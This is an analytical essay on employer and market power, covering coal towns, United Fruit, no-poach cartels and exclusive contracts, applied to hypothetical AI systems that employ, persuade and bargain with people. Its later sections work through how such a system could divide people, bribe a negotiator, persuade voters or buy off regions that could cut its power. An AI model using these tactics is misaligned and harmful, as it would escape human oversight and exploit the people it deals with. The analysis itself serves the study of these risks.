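Naidu and Carr quote the economist Milton Friedman's argument that other employers protect a worker from coercion by any single employer. The coal and banana evidence largely supports Friedman, but the protection depends on the other employers deciding independently. Adam Smith warned, in a passage quoted in IZA's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2022), that anyone who thinks employers rarely collude is "as ignorant of the world as of the subject".

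Such agreements are usually illegal, so researchers rarely get to observe them. Nineteenth-century Belgium allowed cartels, which let the economists Delabastita and Rubens study collusion among 227 Belgian coal firms between 1845 and 1913. According to Radboud University, they found that wages and employment fell by 6 to 17 per cent after a cartel formed, and were up to 25 per cent lower than in a hypothetical market without collusion. Wages and employment also fall together when a single employer restricts hiring.

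Technology companies in Silicon Valley secretly made similar agreements. In emails reproduced in Gibson's slides, Apple's Steve Jobs asked Google's Eric Schmidt in 2005 to stop a recruiter from approaching Apple staff, and Schmidt replied that Google would dismiss the person responsible within the hour. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) used salary reports from Glassdoor and the timing of a US Justice Department investigation to compare changes in pay at the colluding firms with changes elsewhere. On average, the agreements lowered salaries by 5.6 per cent, about the same as the markdown in West Virginia's coal towns, even though Silicon Valley had many employers.

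The largest markdowns in Boal and Ransom's survey come from baseball. Until 1976, contracts tied each player to one team, and players received less than half of the revenue they brought in, possibly as little as a seventh. These restrictions applied only within a league, so a second league protected players more than having dozens of teams under the same rules did. Rival leagues appeared in 1882, 1901 and 1913, and pay rose rapidly each time. When the dominant league bought out or merged with its rival, salaries usually fell by about half.

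### If the employer is an AI system

An AI system that hires for a company is often one employer among many. Luna's two shop workers in San Francisco can look for other jobs in the city, so Luna has about as much power over their wages as a human manager would. The coal and banana precedents are more relevant to an AI system with its own aims that has become the main or only buyer of human labour.

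Miners could move to another mine and banana workers could pick coffee, but if one AI system employed everyone who worked for pay, anyone who quit would have to live on savings, land, public support or trade with other people. If a 1 per cent pay cut led only 0.25 per cent of workers to quit, the formula would give a wage of 20 per cent of what workers bring in. The elasticity would rise as pay approached what people could get without the AI system, because more of them would leave. Farmland, savings and a public income can therefore keep wages up even if few people live on them, unless the AI system also controls them.

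Coal and banana companies also had to recruit outsiders, and a bad reputation made this harder. Fishback found that conditions at the mines varied with how scarce labour was. An AI system that already employed a whole population would recruit mostly young people with no other employer to compare it with. It would still have to offer good terms to people who were free not to train for a difficult job, but it would have less need to do so if it was replacing workers with machines. Its patience would help workers only if those who quit could stay away. If most of them had to come back within a year, even a very patient employer would lose little by cutting pay.

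The same system might sell people their food, housing and medicine. As long as people can leave, this doesn't necessarily make them worse off, since an employer that charges more has to pay more to keep them. But prices are harder to compare than wages. Fishback notes that coal companies could have exploited this by raising store prices before cutting wages in a downturn. An employer that runs the shops can also undo a minimum wage. If the law raises pay from 40 to 50 and the system raises its prices by a quarter, the new wage buys only what the old one did.

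An employer that also owns its workers' housing has a further advantage, because a worker who refuses its terms may have to move. In the pump example, the technician had a disagreement point of 20 a day from odd jobs, and an even split gave a wage of 40. If a dispute also means eviction, at a cost of 8 a day, the disagreement point falls to 12 and the wage to 36. The technician loses 4 a day even if no eviction takes place. Workers facing a single AI employer would therefore have good reason to keep it from owning their housing, whatever rent it offered.

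Governments had authority over United Fruit and the coal companies, with uneven results. In 1904 Costa Rica barred the sale of the disputed land back to United Fruit. The US government investigated both the coal towns and the Silicon Valley agreements. But the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the technology workers' losses at $3.1 billion or more and the damages the firms paid at $435 million, or about 14 cents for each dollar lost. A penalty that small wouldn't deter an AI system that cared only about its resources. Even a large penalty would work only if the government could collect it, which is doubtful if the government needs the same system to run its courts, police or tax office.

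Governments can also take away workers' ability to leave. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten contrast United Fruit with systems of forced labour, including forced rubber production in the Congo and the *mita* in Peru, under which the Spanish colonial state drafted people to work in the mines. Employers in these systems did not have to provide schools and hospitals to attract workers. Researchers have found that the affected areas were often still poorer generations later.

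## When human inputs stop being scarce

Coal and banana companies had to attract workers because they could not run without them. An AI system may be able to use an hour of machine work instead of an hour of human work, and in that case it has no reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost.

Suppose an AI substitute for a technician costs 60 an hour and the technician's reservation wage is 20. A single buyer that splits the difference pays 40, and competing buyers pay 60. If the substitute's cost falls to 15, it is below the reservation wage, so nobody hires the technician.

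| Cost of the substitute | Wage from one buyer | Wage from competing buyers | Gain from rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 30 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 15 | no job | no job | 0 |

Competition among buyers raises a technician's wage by half the gap between the substitute's cost and the technician's reservation wage, but it also makes the technician lose more when the substitute gets cheaper. If the substitute's cost falls by 1 an hour, the technician's hourly wage falls by 1 with several buyers and by 0.50 with one.

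Competition between AI systems raises the wage only if there are more places than people to fill them. Suppose rival systems have 100 places, each worth 60 an hour to fill with a person, and nobody will work for less than 20. With 99 applicants the wage is 60, but with 120 it is 20, because those who miss out undercut the rest. In practice, the fall would be less abrupt because some people would drop out before the wage reached 20. Automation elsewhere can lower wages even in jobs that no machine can do, because more people then apply for them.

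It can also be hard to tell whether an AI agent could replace a person. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which running one copy of an AI agent costs 1 and people can get 0.25 without working. Before AI arrives, six coders working together earn 1.49 each. When six writers join them, everyone earns 4.13, though no one's skills have changed. A coordinator who is poor at both tasks would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in a firm. To replace such a coordinator, an AI agent has to match what they add to the team, which a test of individual skill may miss.

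People can also lose work that they do more cheaply than an AI system. Suppose a person can do the middle one of three steps for 5, and an AI system can do it for 8. The AI system does the other two steps, and each check of its work costs 4. Its work needs one check if it does all three steps, but two if the person does the middle one. The middle step and the checks then cost 13 with the person and 12 without. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that, however large a person's advantage at a step, the costs of the neighbouring steps can make it cheaper to leave the step to AI.

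### Comparative advantage

The best-known argument for lasting human work rests on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do best relative to their other options, even if someone else is better at everything. Noahpinion's blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* applies this to medicine. In its example, some computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The computing power should go to engineering and the human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times as productive as a doctor.

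The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. Computing power, or compute, does this because people can work without it. In the example, matching the human doctor's hour would take a fifth of the compute, and that fifth would earn $400 in engineering. The patient gets only $200 of value from the hour, so the doctor can charge up to $200. If chips became so plentiful that the full amount of compute had no use worth more than $100, the fifth needed to match the doctor would cost only $20. Noahpinion expects the value of compute to keep rising instead, because AI will make society richer and a richer society will want more of everything.

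Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land and care they needed became more valuable for other uses. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar argument about people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in all kinds of work. He starts with a standard formula for output,

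*Y* = *A L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *A* is technology, *L* is labour including AGI, *K* is capital and *W* is land. If labour and capital both grow by a factor *n* while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of *n*<sup>−*c*</sup>. With *c* at 0.1, a hundredfold increase cuts wages by 37 per cent. Technology would have to improve by 58 per cent to make up for it.

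Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years but not forever, because technology has physical limits. Before machines could replace people, wages below subsistence would eventually have made workers scarcer. With AGI, wages could fall to the cost of running it, which may be lower than the cost of feeding a person. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

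Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that an AI system will trade at all. The principle compares trade with no trade, but an AI system might have a third option, which is to take what it wants. Suppose a farmer's work saves an AI system 10 a day, but the farm would be worth 50 a day to it as the site of a data centre. If the law protects the farmer's property, the system has to buy or rent the land, and the farmer may do well out of the deal. If the law doesn't, the system would gain more by taking the farm than by trading with the farmer. Noahpinion assumes that people own the AI, and lists AI systems gaining ownership of their own means of production as something to worry about.

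### Economic models of wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled how wages change as machines learn to do more complex tasks. In their model, machines or people can do the simpler tasks, only people can do the rest, and the economy needs both kinds of task. While machines can do few tasks, labour is scarce and earns more than capital. Once machines can do enough of the tasks, some people have to take work that a machine could do, and everyone's wage falls to what an equally productive machine earns.

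Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With equal amounts, the threshold is one half. With ten times as much capital as labour, it is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In Korinek and Suh's example of the second case, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before the share reaches the threshold. High and rising wages are therefore poor evidence that labour will stay scarce.

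Investment works in the other direction, because more capital makes people scarcer. Korinek and Suh simulated this race:

- **Slow automation.** If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise roughly in step.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise a little, then collapse before machines can do everything.
- **AGI in 5 years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
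- **A burst of automation.** Wages collapse at first, but some tasks remain that only people can do. From about year nine, enough capital has built up for wages to grow again.

The parameters of these simulations imply that wages in the AGI scenarios fall from about 1.40 at the start to 0.50 after the collapse, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Output meanwhile grows by 18 per cent a year. Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. If minerals account for a tenth of the value of output, wages peak after about 10 years even when automation is slow, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

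In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any work given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. Machines then take over all the work that growth depends on, such as energy production and logistics. People may keep some of the rest, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, but it won't pay more than the cost of the compute that could do it. In Restrepo's account, people keep this work because so many of them are available that they cost less than machines.

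In Restrepo's basic model, the price of compute settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing, contrary to Noahpinion's expectation. In an extension where AI also does science, better technology keeps making compute more valuable, which implies that wages grow too, but labour's share of income still falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that all computers together might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. On those estimates, ten billion brains would supply about one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of all computing power.

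Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so if they earn more outside it, they have gained from AGI. This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy with no compute. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, too, people earn the same when machines can do everything as when machines can do nothing. They earn more in between, and wages collapse when they lose that premium.

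Both models assume competitive markets, so they describe what people would earn from rival buyers. A single buyer could pay less.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about the near future. They estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, labour's share of output is above the level at which wages would be highest. More automation should therefore raise wages even as labour's share falls. They attribute 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. Their findings fit the rising part of Korinek and Suh's curve and are compatible with a later collapse in wages.

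Pay in the remaining jobs can also be misleading. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show that average pay in them can hold steady or rise while total labour income shrinks, because there are fewer jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that a high wage may last only until someone finds a way to measure the results of the work, after which pay falls towards the cost of compute.

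### Consent and the cost of persuasion

Society can also choose to keep some work human. Korinek and Suh find that if it reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. The law already reserves some roles for people for the sake of legitimacy.

However, an AI system that needs people's consent can try to persuade them instead of paying them. If a town must vote on whether to allow a data centre, for example, the AI system behind the project won't pay a household more for its support than it would cost to persuade it.

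In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

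Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the AI systems had to write as briefly and slowly as people do. Normally they replied with 294 words in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The extra text let the AI systems make about 37 factual claims in a conversation, compared with 12 under these limits, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Limiting how much and how fast an AI system writes might therefore make consent harder to win.

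AI systems were also better at getting people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although there was a small effect on a broader measure of attitudes.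 Forty per cent of these participants never came across the subject. In a separate group, one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

These results suggest that the main cost of persuasion is getting people's attention. If it costs 10 to get someone to sit through an open conversation, and a hundred conversations win 21 supporters, each supporter costs about 48. The AI system in the town would then have no reason to pay a household more than 48 for its vote.

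The timing of the decision matters too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the town voted that long after the campaign, each supporter would cost about seven times as much, unless the AI system kept talking to people. Consent that people can withdraw later would also be harder to win cheaply than a single signature.

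Rivalry between AI systems can help only in some cases. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot was covertly arguing with them rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. If another chatbot were available, they could switch. Rivals with opposing interests might also expose each other's false claims. But if ten AI systems all want to build data centres and can persuade people at the same low cost, competition won't make them pay more for consent than persuasion would cost.

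### Whether rivalry speeds up the replacement of people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers and taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens. Competition drives the process, because companies that insist on human workers and oversight lose business to companies that don't. Owners who would rather keep their staff may have to replace them to survive.

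Kulveit and colleagues add that people have less reason to learn a skill they expect machines to take over, so machines take it over sooner. Employers also pay taxes and social contributions for human workers but not for AI. If these add a fifth to the wage, an AI substitute that costs 60 limits the wage to 50.

Competition between buyers raises wages, which may strengthen the incentive to automate. Suppose someone invents a substitute for the technician that costs 45 an hour instead of 60. Competing buyers have been paying the technician 60, so the first to adopt the substitute saves 15 an hour. A single buyer has been paying 40 and wouldn't adopt it, but could cut the wage to 32.50 by threatening to, which saves 7.50 an hour, half as much as the first competing buyer saves.

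That advantage lasts only until the others adopt the machine too, while a single buyer keeps its saving. If rivals could copy one another quickly, a single buyer might therefore invest more in automation than they would. Similarly, Rubens estimates that employers in the Illinois coal mines would have used more cutting machines if they had had more bargaining power. So it is unclear whether many AI systems would replace people faster than one would. A single system could afford to keep employing people at a loss because no competitor would undercut it, but it would need a reason to do so.

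Noahpinion expects governments to step in before people go hungry, by taxing the owners of AI or limiting its use of energy. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep acting in people's interests. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence policy. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish between two outcomes. In one, people grow richer but control an ever smaller share of the economy, much as in Restrepo's model. In the other, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford the basics.

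*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind, which it says assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Edhan and Hellman's model offers one reason progress might be interrupted. Automation needs investment, and some of the money comes from workers' savings. If machines replace workers too quickly, those savings run out and automation may stall. This gives people some leverage until income from machines and other capital can pay for further automation on its own, a point that Edhan and Hellman call breakaway. They also find that investors who expect breakaway may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful to them.

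## How AI systems could bargain with people one at a time

Workers can use their savings as leverage only if many of them withhold the money together. One household that stops investing changes nothing, and neither does one voter who opposes a data centre. An AI system can therefore deal with people separately and pay only those whose agreement it needs.

Suppose three players have 12 points to divide, and any two can settle the division without the third. If two people agree to take 6 each, an AI system in the third seat can offer one of them 7 and keep 5. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ran this game with 2,234 people and told them that some of their opponents were AI, although every player was human. In opening offers, players presented as human offered a "human" opponent 3.3 points on average and an "AI" opponent 2.4. When they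 faced one of each and made a two-player deal, it was with the "human" 63 per cent of the time. For players presented as AI, who didn't know their own label, the figure was 53 per cent. People seem to favour one another somewhat, but many still made a deal that left another "human" with nothing. The "AI" players also had no special skill at finding the person most willing to switch sides.

### Buying out a few people

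Exclusive contracts are one way to exploit these divisions. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) studies contracts in which customers promise not to buy from anyone else. The exclusion is "naked" if its only purpose is to keep a rival out. In its opening example, a market has 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them to cover its costs. An incumbent that signs up 86 leaves only 14 free, so the rival stays away and all 100 customers pay the monopoly price.

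Suppose three groups of people each gain 10 from having a second AI system to deal with, and the second system survives only if at least two groups are free to use it. The first system gains 24, or 8 from each group, if it is the only one. It pays two groups 10 each to deal only with it, so the second system closes and the first keeps 4. The two groups it paid are no worse off, but the third loses 10 and gets nothing.

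Aaron Director and Edward Levi, of the Chicago school of economics, argued in 1956 that contracts like these would be unprofitable, because customers lose more from a monopoly than the monopolist gains. They would be right if the second system could survive on one group, since the incumbent would have to pay the three groups a total of 30 to gain 24. But if the second system needs two groups to survive, the incumbent can leave one unpaid.

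The danger is therefore greatest when a rival needs many customers to survive. This could easily be true of AI companies, which spend heavily on training a model before they earn anything from it. An AI system that already had its own computing power and money might need no customers, in which case exclusive contracts would not drive it out. The same reasoning applies when AI systems hire people. If a second system needs 50 technicians to run a data centre, the first can keep it out by signing exclusive contracts with enough of the available technicians.

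### Signing because everyone else will

The incumbent may not have to pay 10. Suppose it offers each group 1, and each expects the other two to accept. A group that refuses can't save the second system, so it loses 10, while signing reduces its loss to 9. All three therefore sign, the incumbent pays 3 and keeps 21, and the groups are 27 worse off. If each group had expected the others to refuse, it would have refused too, and they would have lost nothing.

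Approaching the groups in turn makes this more reliable. If the first group refuses, the incumbent can still buy the other two for 20, so the first group can't protect itself and might as well take a token payment. The incumbent then needs only one more signature. The second group knows that the third would sign for 10, so it also accepts a token payment. In theory, the incumbent gets both signatures for almost nothing because it would pay the later groups more if an earlier one refused.

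Rasmusen and colleagues show that this can work even if buying all the necessary signatures would lose money. In another of their examples, 90 of 100 customers must sign, each would lose 14, and the incumbent would gain 10 per customer. Paying 14 for each of the 90 signatures would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the incumbent would gain. But suppose it has already bought 70. It would gain 300 from the other 30 customers, so it would pay 280 for the last 20 signatures. The next ten customers therefore can't stop it by refusing, and they sign for nothing. Once the first 70 customers see that the incumbent will succeed anyway, they sign for nothing too.

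People in experiments are more stubborn than theory predicts. In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) had 198 students play in groups of one incumbent and two buyers. If both buyers refused the incumbent's offers, each earned 500 points. If either signed, each earned 165, and a buyer who signed also got whatever the incumbent had promised. In theory, an incumbent that approached the buyers in turn would need to pay at most 1 point.

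| How the incumbent made its offers | Games in which it kept the rival out | Average cost to the incumbent when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The same offer to both buyers at once | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers to both buyers at once | 59% | 254 |
| In turn, with the first offer public | 81% | 248 |
| In turn, with the first offer secret | 74% | 261 |

The first buyer almost never accepted an offer of 35 points or less, so incumbents had to pay far more than the theory predicts. But the payments of about 250 points covered little more than a third of the 670 points that two buyers lost when the rival stayed out. Incumbents who could make the two buyers different offers at the same time earned an average of 119 points when they offered one buyer enough to guarantee a signature and the other less, compared with 183 when they left each buyer unsure what the other would do.

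An AI system could probably apply these methods more thoroughly than a human salesperson. It could talk to thousands of people in any order it chose, learn from their refusals, and keep each conversation private. In another version of the experiment, buyers who received offers at the same time could not see each other's. Incumbents kept the rival out about as often as when both buyers got the same offer, and paid less to do it.

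### Bargaining together

The three groups have enough at stake to defeat the incumbent if they cooperate. Suppose one group has already signed. Keeping the second system viable is worth 10 to each of the other two groups, or 20 in total, but one more signature is worth only 16 to the incumbent. If the incumbent offers the second group 15 to sign, the third can offer it 6 to refuse. By refusing, the second group ends up with 16 and the third with 4. This works only if the groups hear about the offer in time and trust each other to pay.

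Rasmusen and colleagues think exclusion is unlikely if customers can communicate easily, but they note that an incumbent can make offers that expire before customers have time to confer. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested the effect of communication in an experiment. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, communication made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. But among buyers who could communicate, exclusion was more likely if the seller could offer them different terms. A group chat may therefore be of limited use to people if an AI system can still pay them separately.

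Unions go further than talking because their members agree to accept or reject terms together. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power on one side of a market tends to produce an organised response on the other, which he called countervailing power. His examples included the strong unions that had formed in industries with large employers, such as steel, and the retail chains that had forced down large manufacturers' prices. People have most reason to organise where their counterpart is strongest, because a powerful firm earns profits they can win a share of. He also wanted governments to help groups too weak to organise by themselves.

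His argument gives some reason to expect people to organise against a dominant AI system, but not necessarily in time. Unions took decades to build, while an AI system could contact every technician in a country in one afternoon. Even a union of every technician couldn't push wages above the cost of a robot that does the same work. Two powerful sides may also share the gains at other people's expense. For example, a technicians' union might accept high wages for its members in return for helping the AI system keep out competitors.

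Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model why people might fail to unite. In their model, the companies and investors who want AI to replace workers face a movement of people who want AI to assist workers instead. If the movement has *m* parts, its opponents have *n*, and the opponents are *s* times as strong overall, the movement wins each battle with probability

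1/(1 + *sm*/*n*).

The two sides fight until one has lost all its parts. If a single opponent is twice as strong as the movement, the movement wins the conflict a third of the time when united and a sixth of the time when split into three parts. Division can help against a much weaker opponent, because the opponent has to defeat every part separately.

Uniting requires members to give something up now and benefits them only if the movement wins. In this example, unity raises the chance of winning by about a sixth, so members gain from it only if winning is worth at least six times what they give up. People who give little weight to the future, or who underestimate what they could lose, won't unite. Neither will people who believe the other side is certain to win or certain to lose, because unity then seems to make no difference. Any member can veto unity in this model, which makes it harder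 to achieve than in the example with three groups, where the second AI system survives if one group defects.

### Rules against separate deals

A government could ban exclusive contracts. Rasmusen and colleagues describe American cases in which courts objected to this kind of conduct. The aluminium producer Alcoa got electricity companies to promise not to supply other aluminium makers, and the newspaper *Lorain Journal* refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised with its rival.

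Some exclusive contracts are useful, though. A company may be more willing to train workers or build equipment for a customer if it knows they won't leave for a competitor. Courts therefore have to work out what a contract is for. Boone and colleagues suggest looking at the order of the offers, because a company that wants to protect an investment has no obvious reason to approach its customers one after another. This test would be less useful against an AI system that could negotiate with everyone at once and still vary the terms. A ban on exclusive contracts may also miss deals that have much the same effect, such as a discount for people who do nearly all their business with one system.

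Another option is a most-favoured-customer clause, which entitles everyone to the best terms that anyone gets. If the incumbent in the example pays two groups 10 each, it must also offer 10 to the third. That would total 30, more than the 24 it gains, so it can no longer profit by paying groups in full for their loss. But the clause doesn't stop it from offering every group 1. The equal offers in Boone and colleagues' experiment resemble those the clause would produce, and the incumbent still kept the rival out in 53 per cent of games. Landeo and Spier's results suggest that the clause would work better if people could also talk to each other.

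Even when the clause protects people against separate deals, they lose some of the benefit of competition. If the incumbent wants to win over one group by improving that group's terms by 5, it has to give all three groups the same improvement, for a total of 15, so it may not bother.

### One negotiator for everyone

A state could bargain on behalf of all three groups and forbid separate deals. It would refuse any exclusive contract that paid less than 30, and the incumbent would not offer more than 24. Unlike a voluntary union, a state can bind people who would rather make their own deal.

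But the AI system then needs to win over only one party. If a minister who can sign for all three groups accepts a private benefit worth 5, the system keeps 19 and the groups lose 30. The system gives up less this way than if it gave two groups 10 each. The benefit could be help with an election campaign, a job after leaving office, or flattering advice from an AI system that the minister uses every day, so it need not be an illegal bribe. Representatives can fail the people they represent even when a court can overrule them, as Paramount's directors failed their shareholders.

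Mohseni raises a related problem with proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Whoever controls what AI systems need has the leverage, and the rest of the population depends on how that group treats them. In his computed example, a small elite with this control stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Everyone else becomes worse off much earlier unless the AI cares about them. People could therefore be better off on average while most were worse off.

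If any deal required a public vote, an AI system would gain less by bribing the negotiator. The system could try to persuade voters instead, but a second vote several months later would make this harder because the effects of persuasion fade. People could also appoint several negotiators who all have to agree, so the system would have to win over every one of them.

### One counterpart or several with human clients

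A single AI system has no rival to exclude, but it can still divide people who threaten it together. Suppose three regions supply its electricity, and a threat to cut the power works only if at least two of them take part. The system can buy off two regions and ignore the third, which can't carry out the threat alone. Since people's leverage over a single counterpart depends heavily on joint threats, separate deals could remove most of that leverage.

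Competition between AI systems for human clients doesn't always protect people. Suppose two systems would each gain 24 from being the only one left. They bid for exclusive contracts with two of the three groups until the winner pays 12 to each. Those two groups each lose 10 and receive 12, for a net gain of 2. The third group loses 10 and receives nothing, so people are 6 worse off in total, even though the winner has paid out its entire gain. Simultaneous bidding raises the payment for signing, but people still lose overall if the contracts end everyone's access to a second bidder.

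The bidding would often be less even than this. If both systems survived and competed, each might earn very little, so a system bidding only to stay in business could not match an incumbent bidding for a monopoly. Rasmusen and colleagues point out that a newcomer could in theory use exclusive contracts to drive out established firms, but they think an incumbent is more likely to succeed because it already knows its customers and people tend to expect the existing arrangement to continue.

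Clients of different AI systems may also have trouble bargaining together. A town whose jobs depend on one system could oppose a strike that would help a competing system, and each system would have reason to encourage such opposition. Rival systems might press individuals to stay loyal, as Canadian fur trading companies did with trappers.

Exclusion is probably most likely when one system leads and a few weaker ones need customers to survive. Several strong systems would be harder to exclude, and each would have a reason to warn people about the others' contracts. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) reports a follow-up experiment in which buyers were better at coordinating to let a rival in when the rival could communicate with them. People facing a single AI system would have no rival to help them coordinate.

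## Competition before the choice, dependence after it

An AI system can keep its customers without exclusive contracts. Once people have arranged their work around it, switching may be too expensive or disruptive, even if several rivals compete for their business.

The economist Oliver Williamson called this change from competition to dependence the fundamental transformation. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009) explains that a contract may attract many bidders at first but leave each side with few realistic alternatives once it is running. This happens when someone invests in a machine, a site or a skill that is worth less with any other partner. Some of these investments are obvious from the start, but others build up as people learn on the job.

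### Hold-up

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover $4,000 for the press and $1,500 in running costs. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut the payment to just above $3,500, and the owner is still better off accepting. This is hold-up, which means worsening the terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot take elsewhere without a loss.

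Without the second publisher, the owner's best alternative would be to move the press, which would bring in $1,000 a day after running costs. The first publisher could then cut the payment to about $2,500. The second publisher therefore saves the owner up to $1,000 a day, even if it never uses the press.

The owner can also hold up the publisher by threatening to stop the press. This may be illegal, but a newspaper can't wait for a court to rule. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry, usually don't.

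People and AI systems could exploit each other's dependence in the same way. A town that closes its control room and lets an AI system run its water supply is vulnerable to worse terms later. So is an AI system that builds a data centre next to a town's power station, since the town can then charge more for electricity. An AI system that expected this might bring its own generators or build somewhere else.

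### What switching costs do to prices

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys models of switching costs, the costs of moving from one supplier to another. In the simplest model, identical suppliers compete for a customer over two periods and can't commit to later prices.

Suppose a town wants an AI system to run its water supply for two years. Two systems can each do the work at a cost of 100 a year, and switching after the first year would cost the town 30. In year two the rival offers a price of 100, so the current supplier can charge just under 130. Both systems factor this into their first-year bids, and each will bid up to 30 below cost to win the town. The first-year price falls to 70, and the town pays 200 in total, as it would if switching were free.

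The town gets the discount even if it doesn't foresee the increase, because identical, far-sighted suppliers compete to offer it. But foresight matters if the suppliers differ. Suppose system A's cost will fall to 80 in year two while B's stays at 100. A could then charge 130 in year two, but B could charge only 110, because A would be offering 80. B therefore has to charge at least 90 in year one to avoid a loss over the two years. If the town compares only first-year prices, A wins at just under 90 and the town pays about 220 in total. If the town compares two-year totals, A has to cut its first-year price to 70 to match B's total of 200.

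The discount may also fail to reach the people who will pay the higher price. Farrell and Klemperer note that suppliers may spend their expected profits on marketing rather than on discounts, or avoid very low prices that attract customers who leave when the offer ends. In the town, one council might spend the 30 it saved and leave the next council to find the extra 30. A supplier can also lower service quality in year two instead of raising the price. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise suppliers' profits in most markets.

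The two-year example exaggerates what a long-standing customer loses each year. If customers are likely to stay for many years, a rival will pay much of the cost of moving to win them. In a version of the model with free entry, where suppliers value a customer's business next year at 90 per cent of the same business this year, they charge new customers 73 and existing ones 103. The existing customer pays only 3 a year above cost, as long as new suppliers keep arriving.

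### When the cost of switching grows

The cost of leaving may rise after the town signs up, for example if its engineers retire and the local college stops training new ones. The table shows the prices in the two-year model, assuming that both systems correctly predict the switching cost and that the town would pay at least 250 rather than go without.

| Cost of switching in year two | Price in year one | Price in year two |
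|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 70 | 130 |
| 90 | 10 | 190 |
| 150 | −50 | 250 |

The total is always 200, but in the last row the supplier would have to pay the town 50 to sign up. Suppliers may be unwilling to do this, since some customers would take the money and leave. The town is also worse off if nobody expects the switching cost to grow. If both systems bid as though it will be 30 and it turns out to be 90, the town pays 70 and then 190, or 260 in total.

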